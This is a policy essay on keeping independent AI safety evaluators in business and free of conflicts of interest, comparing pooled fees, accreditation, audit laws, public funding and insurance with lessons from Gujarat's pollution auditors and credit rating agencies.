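The cars sprayed a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. For more than five years the companies discussed the technology at regular meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission found that each company learned from this that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

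This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, as the companies had not fixed prices. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the opening through which drivers added AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop software to control its dosage.

AI developers could draw the line in a similar place. They could agree on a common format for reporting dangerous behaviour, or build a shared tool for measuring it. They should not agree to avoid guardrails stronger than the standard requires. Such an agreement would badly hurt specialist vendors, because many of them sell protection beyond the minimum.

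### Safeguards for a standards body

Hydrolevel had no vote on the subcommittee that judged its product. SAFA should therefore open its committees to evaluators, guardrail makers and smaller developers, at fees they can afford. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation also favour standards that anyone affected can help write. But evaluators might vote in their own interest for expensive compulsory tests, so no single group should have a majority, and members should not vote on a competitor's product.

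SAFA should publish its criteria for accrediting auditors and approving tests, and its reasons for each refusal. It can still keep individual test questions secret. Any standard should set a minimum and leave members free to exceed it.

A rejected company needs to be able to appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. It also needs a quick decision, since a start-up with six months of cash could close before a slow panel decided. Hydrolevel's experience also supports a rule that SAFA should not issue even an informal opinion about a company's product before the company has had a chance to reply.

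Government observers could attend meetings and read the minutes, which would let them notice if a discussion of testing turned into one about launch dates. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered to play a similar role. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes that the institute contribute expertise to industry standards without making them compulsory.

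An observer can also be too close to the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed safety deadlines with six large companies. If that agreement later harmed smaller firms, the FTC might have to investigate something its own chairman had helped to produce. Observers should therefore come from more than one agency, and none should be able to promise immunity.

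Developers should also decide separately what to pay for a test and whom to hire, though they can agree on what a thorough test includes. If they agreed to pay at most $300,000 for an assessment that costs a small evaluator $350,000 to carry out, no developer would cover the evaluator's costs. A joint promise to hire only SAFA-accredited auditors could do similar damage, because an evaluator that was refused accreditation would be shut out of the whole market. Each developer should remain free to hire an evaluator that SAFA has rejected.

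## How should independent evaluators be chosen and paid?

Someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator, and the evaluator should not lose income for writing a harsh report. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, which could give safety ventures a lot of new work. But the companies will choose the auditors and pay many of them.

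### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord with the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, to give the staff who do this enough authority, to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way to enforce it.

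Two months later, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. But Stan notes that no date applies to the audit itself. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and leaving the rest undecided.

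The accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules, but nothing in the accord stops a developer from hiring the firm that designed its safety controls to audit them.

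Anthropic and OpenAI have already named evaluators. Anthropic chose Accenture on 18 September, before the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and that SecureBio, which studies biological risks, was also an evaluator. It also said that Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named any evaluators by early December.

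### Specialists or large firms?

Five of the six organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have named are specialists. The sixth, Accenture, probably has the most money behind it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than Goodfire raised in its largest funding round. Faculty, a British specialist that Accenture bought in January, will lead the work.

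A large firm can supply many staff quickly and depends less on any one client. A $5 million contract would be half the annual revenue of an evaluator that brings in $10 million a year, but less than 0.01 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

However, its size didn't keep the accounting firm Arthur Andersen independent of Enron, whose misleading accounts it approved. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it heavily. More than half of the money was for work other than the audit. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

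Accenture's other business with Anthropic raises the same concern. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

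On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter that would have ruled out the choice. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that payment should not depend on the findings. It also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Several signatories run evaluators that compete with Accenture for this work, so they stand to benefit from the rule, but Andersen's history supports it.

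Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can easily pass a test of financial dependence, but a small evaluator with one main client could fail it. A ban on selling other services to the developer would instead favour specialists over firms like Accenture, because few specialists sell developers anything besides evaluations. A sensible rule would include both tests, which would exclude some large firms and some specialists.

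Other large firms are interested too. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Duggan (2026) advises company boards on behalf of EY, one of the four largest accounting firms. Deloitte and PwC, two of the other three, are Anthropic partners and already help businesses adopt Claude.

Europe's experience suggests that big accounting firms may get most of the routine work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. In the first round, the big accounting firms took most of the contracts, including EY for Meta and KPMG for TikTok. A specialist, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. AI developers may divide the work similarly, with accountants checking whether a company followed its procedures and specialists testing the models. Specialists would then survive, but some would be subcontractors to a larger firm that controlled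 what was made public.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could cause serious pollution must get a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, each factory chose an auditor approved by the state regulator and paid them directly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help.

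The researchers studied 473 factories for two years and randomly chose 233 for the new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory could neither choose the auditor nor withhold payment. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been accurate earned more.

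Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the researchers measured 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the difference wasn't simply that the experiment had attracted more honest auditors.

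The factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements or a fixed fee. AI evaluators also have a harder job. An engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. And the factories faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas no American agency has to act on a bad report from METR. The experiment is still the best evidence available on how to pay an examiner, because it measured both the reports and the harm they were supposed to reduce.

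### Rival credit rating agencies

The credit rating industry is a warning against relying on more competition as a simpler way to discourage flattery, even though an evaluator known for flattery should lose business to a better one. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the industry for decades, until a smaller agency, Fitch, gained ground.

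*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew by different amounts. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. The ratings were also less closely related to the bonds' interest rates, which suggests that investors noticed.

This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in 2015 and attributed the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings to other differences between industries. But the mechanism is plausible, and a numerical example shows how it could affect AI evaluators.

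Suppose an evaluator hopes to earn $2 million in future profit from a developer. If it has no rivals, a harsh but honest report carries a 10 percent chance of losing that work, for an expected cost of $200,000. If it has four rivals, the chance rises to 60 percent and the expected cost to $1.2 million. Softening the report carries a 10 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the evaluator $5 million in lost reputation, for an expected cost of $500,000. The evaluator therefore does better by being honest when it has no rivals and by softening the report when it has four.

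Assigning evaluators removes the $1.2 million cost of an honest report, because next year's work no longer depends on this year's findings. Repeat tests make a softened report more costly. If they raised the chance of exposure to 40 percent, softening a report would cost the evaluator $2 million on average, and it would do better to be honest even if the developer still chose it.

Competition can improve evaluations when the new evaluator is paid by someone other than the companies it evaluates. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, began rating the same company. An AI evaluator working for hospitals or insurers might put similar pressure on one that works for developers. Who chooses the evaluators therefore matters more than how many there are.

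The pressure also grows when a developer must produce an audit by a deadline, because it then has a stronger reason to find an auditor it expects to be agreeable. A developer that invites an evaluator voluntarily can accept a critical result or end the arrangement.

### Philanthropic funding

Donations let an evaluator work without charging the developer. METR says it has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together many donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says METR deliberately sought funding from foundations outside the field's usual network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Transluce is taking no money for its work at OpenAI. Apollo started with grants but now also has investors and sells software.

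The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major safety donor, led that round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board that year.

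*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. An evaluator might still hesitate to harm a company where its donors have investments or friends, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, is hard to judge. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The ranking may be fair. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* could not find a published SaferAI policy on conflicts of interest, which would help readers decide how much to trust the ranking.

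This problem could grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated could reach $37.8 billion. If 1 percent of that went to evaluators, they would receive $378 million, far more than METR received through the Audacious Project. An evaluator could refuse money from anyone with a large stake in a developer it judges. A less costly option is an endowment with independent trustees, which would keep paying even if the donor became unhappy.

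Donations are also unpredictable. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop looks worse than it was, since American nonprofits often record a grant covering several years as revenue in the first year. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years. Still, an organisation in that position has to persuade a handful of donors to give before the money runs out.

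Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a small safety venture whose founder complained that the field had "effectively one big funder". Frontier developers also released features similar to Coordinal's tools. This is one founder's account, but it shows how free features from large developers can do more damage when a venture has no other source of funding.

### Comparing the remedies

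| Remedy | Survival of safety ventures | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees and assigned auditors | Steady work for those who qualify | Strong on money; developers may still limit access | Developers, through a levy |
| Accreditation | Helps buyers trust new firms, but adds a cost of entry | Weak without other rules | Mostly evaluators |
| Audits required by law | More demand, much of it perhaps for large firms | Depends on who chooses the auditor | Developers |
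| Public contracts and grants | Good for new ventures and unprofitable research | Strong against developers, weaker against the government | Taxpayers |
| Insurance-linked certification | A new market among ordinary businesses | Good for insured losses only | The certified company |

These measures can work together. An audit law creates demand for evaluations, accreditation limits the work to competent firms, and a pool keeps the developer from choosing among them.

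#### Pooled fees

The Gujarat system could work for frontier AI. A public body would charge each developer a levy based on its revenue, keep a list of qualified evaluators, and assign them to developers at random. It would have to make a separate random draw for each kind of work, since a biology team can't check a training run for deception. It would also skip any evaluator with a conflict of interest, which might prevent Accenture from assessing Anthropic.

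If six developers each needed four assessments a year at $1 million apiece, the total would be $24 million, and repeating a tenth of the work would add $2.4 million. The pool would cost only about 13 percent of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in building evaluation capacity. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

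Developers should not run the pool themselves, because agreeing with each other on evaluators' fees could break competition law. An independent body can set fees, as already happens in accounting. Listed American companies pay a compulsory fee that supports the board overseeing their auditors, although the companies still choose the auditors.

An assigned evaluator has less reason to do its work well because it gets work regardless of what it finds, which is why the repeat tests matter. The list of evaluators might also be very short. If only three teams could examine a training run, each would return to the same developer every third year on average, and friendships would form. Assignment also faces political resistance. In 2010 Congress told American financial regulators to study assigning rating agencies to certain complex securities, but the regulators never adopted the idea.

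Nor would a pool give evaluators access to unreleased models, which would still depend on the developers.

#### Accreditation

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks whether an evaluator is competent and follows proper procedures. It would help a new venture that has no famous clients to vouch for it, and would help a hospital tell a careful evaluator from one that just sells certificates.

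Accreditation did not prevent the failures described above. Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who reported false readings, and the American government had formally recognised all three rating agencies. Accreditation can confirm that evaluators know how to find faults, but it doesn't give them a reason to report what they find.

Accredited methods may also become outdated. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) argues that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Rules that required a fixed set of tests would favour firms with many trained staff over a small venture with a better new method. An accreditor should therefore check an evaluator's skill, conflicts of interest and security, but leave it some freedom to choose its methods. A public accreditor would be more independent than the planned industry standards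 body, which *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces to an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

#### Audits required by law

The main American state laws on frontier AI passed without an audit requirement. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but lets the developers decide how much to use them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. An early version of the bill would have required a yearly independent audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

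Congress has made less progress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes provisions on independent verification. But Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump opposes federal legislation.

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. A law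 that leaves this much room for interpretation and is enforced so little won't create enough work to keep many auditors in business.

The EU's AI Act requires outside assessment of some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, but lets most developers assess their own high-risk systems. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A start-up that hired staff to do assessments for the original August 2026 deadline may have to pay them for more than a year before demand arrives.

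A separate, voluntary code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it promise to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, including when a developer has searched early and still can't find a qualified one. So if acquisitions or a lack of money removed the few evaluators who can do this work, developers could skip the outside evaluation without breaking the code.

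A good audit law would copy some of the Digital Services Act's conditions. Under that act, an auditor must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the audit's result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, which was the central weakness of the old Gujarat system.

#### Public contracts and grants

Governments can pay for tests that no developer wants. The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, along with work on professional standards. An earlier government study had counted 84 specialist AI assurance firms in Britain. Split equally, the fund would give each firm about £131,000, roughly the yearly cost of one or two experienced engineers. That could pay for a prototype, but it wouldn't keep a firm going for long.

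A regular contract would do more to help small ventures survive than a single grant. If a health service needed independent tests of every chatbot it bought, several ventures could plan around the income. The contract could also require them to publish the results, which a private buyer might not want.

Public funding makes evaluators depend on the government. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the American government's AI testing centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office. A government that wants its country's developers to win may not welcome a critical report about them. Fixed contracts of several years would protect evaluators better than yearly grants. A rule that ministers can't delay publication would also help.

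#### Insurance and AIUC-1

An insurer that will have to pay for an AI system's mistakes wants an accurate test of it. American insurers helped found what became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they were paying for fires caused by poor electrical equipment. AIUC hopes to do the same for AI agents with its AIUC-1 standard. Desai describes a joint offer from AIUC and the American accountants' institute that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common report on how a company protects data. AIUC-1 requires new tests every quarter, which suits products that change often.

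An insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $5 million, and better testing cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 4 to 2 percent. The testing saves the insurer $100,000 a year, so the insurer would pay up to that amount for it. If a failure would cause $200 million in harm, the same testing is worth $4 million a year to society. Insurance can therefore pay for tests of a shop's AI customer-service agent, but it would pay for far too little testing of a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe.

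AIUC has a conflict of interest too, since it wrote the standard and sells the insurance. If a competitor offered an easier certificate, AIUC might relax its own to keep customers. Accredited outside firms can run the tests, which helps, but the company seeking the certificate would usually pay them.

### Small developers

Audits, like accreditation, are hardest for small companies to afford. A developer with $4 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on a $400,000 audit. Desai, whose firm would earn some of those fees, accepts that smaller developers must be able to afford the process. If they couldn't, an audit rule meant to support small safety ventures could drive small developers out of the market, including some that make safer products.

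California applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This exempts almost every start-up, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company with 30 staff could release a biology model that helps people design viruses, and an outside evaluator should test that model even if the company has no revenue.

A better rule would require testing according to what a model can do and set the fee according to what its developer earns. The small biology company might pay $5,000 for a $400,000 assessment, with the levy on larger developers covering the rest. Companies that adapt someone else's model could rely on the original assessment and test only what they changed. For example, a start-up that turns an open model into a reading tutor would need to show that the tutor is safe for children, but wouldn't have to pay to retest whether the underlying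 model can attack a power grid.
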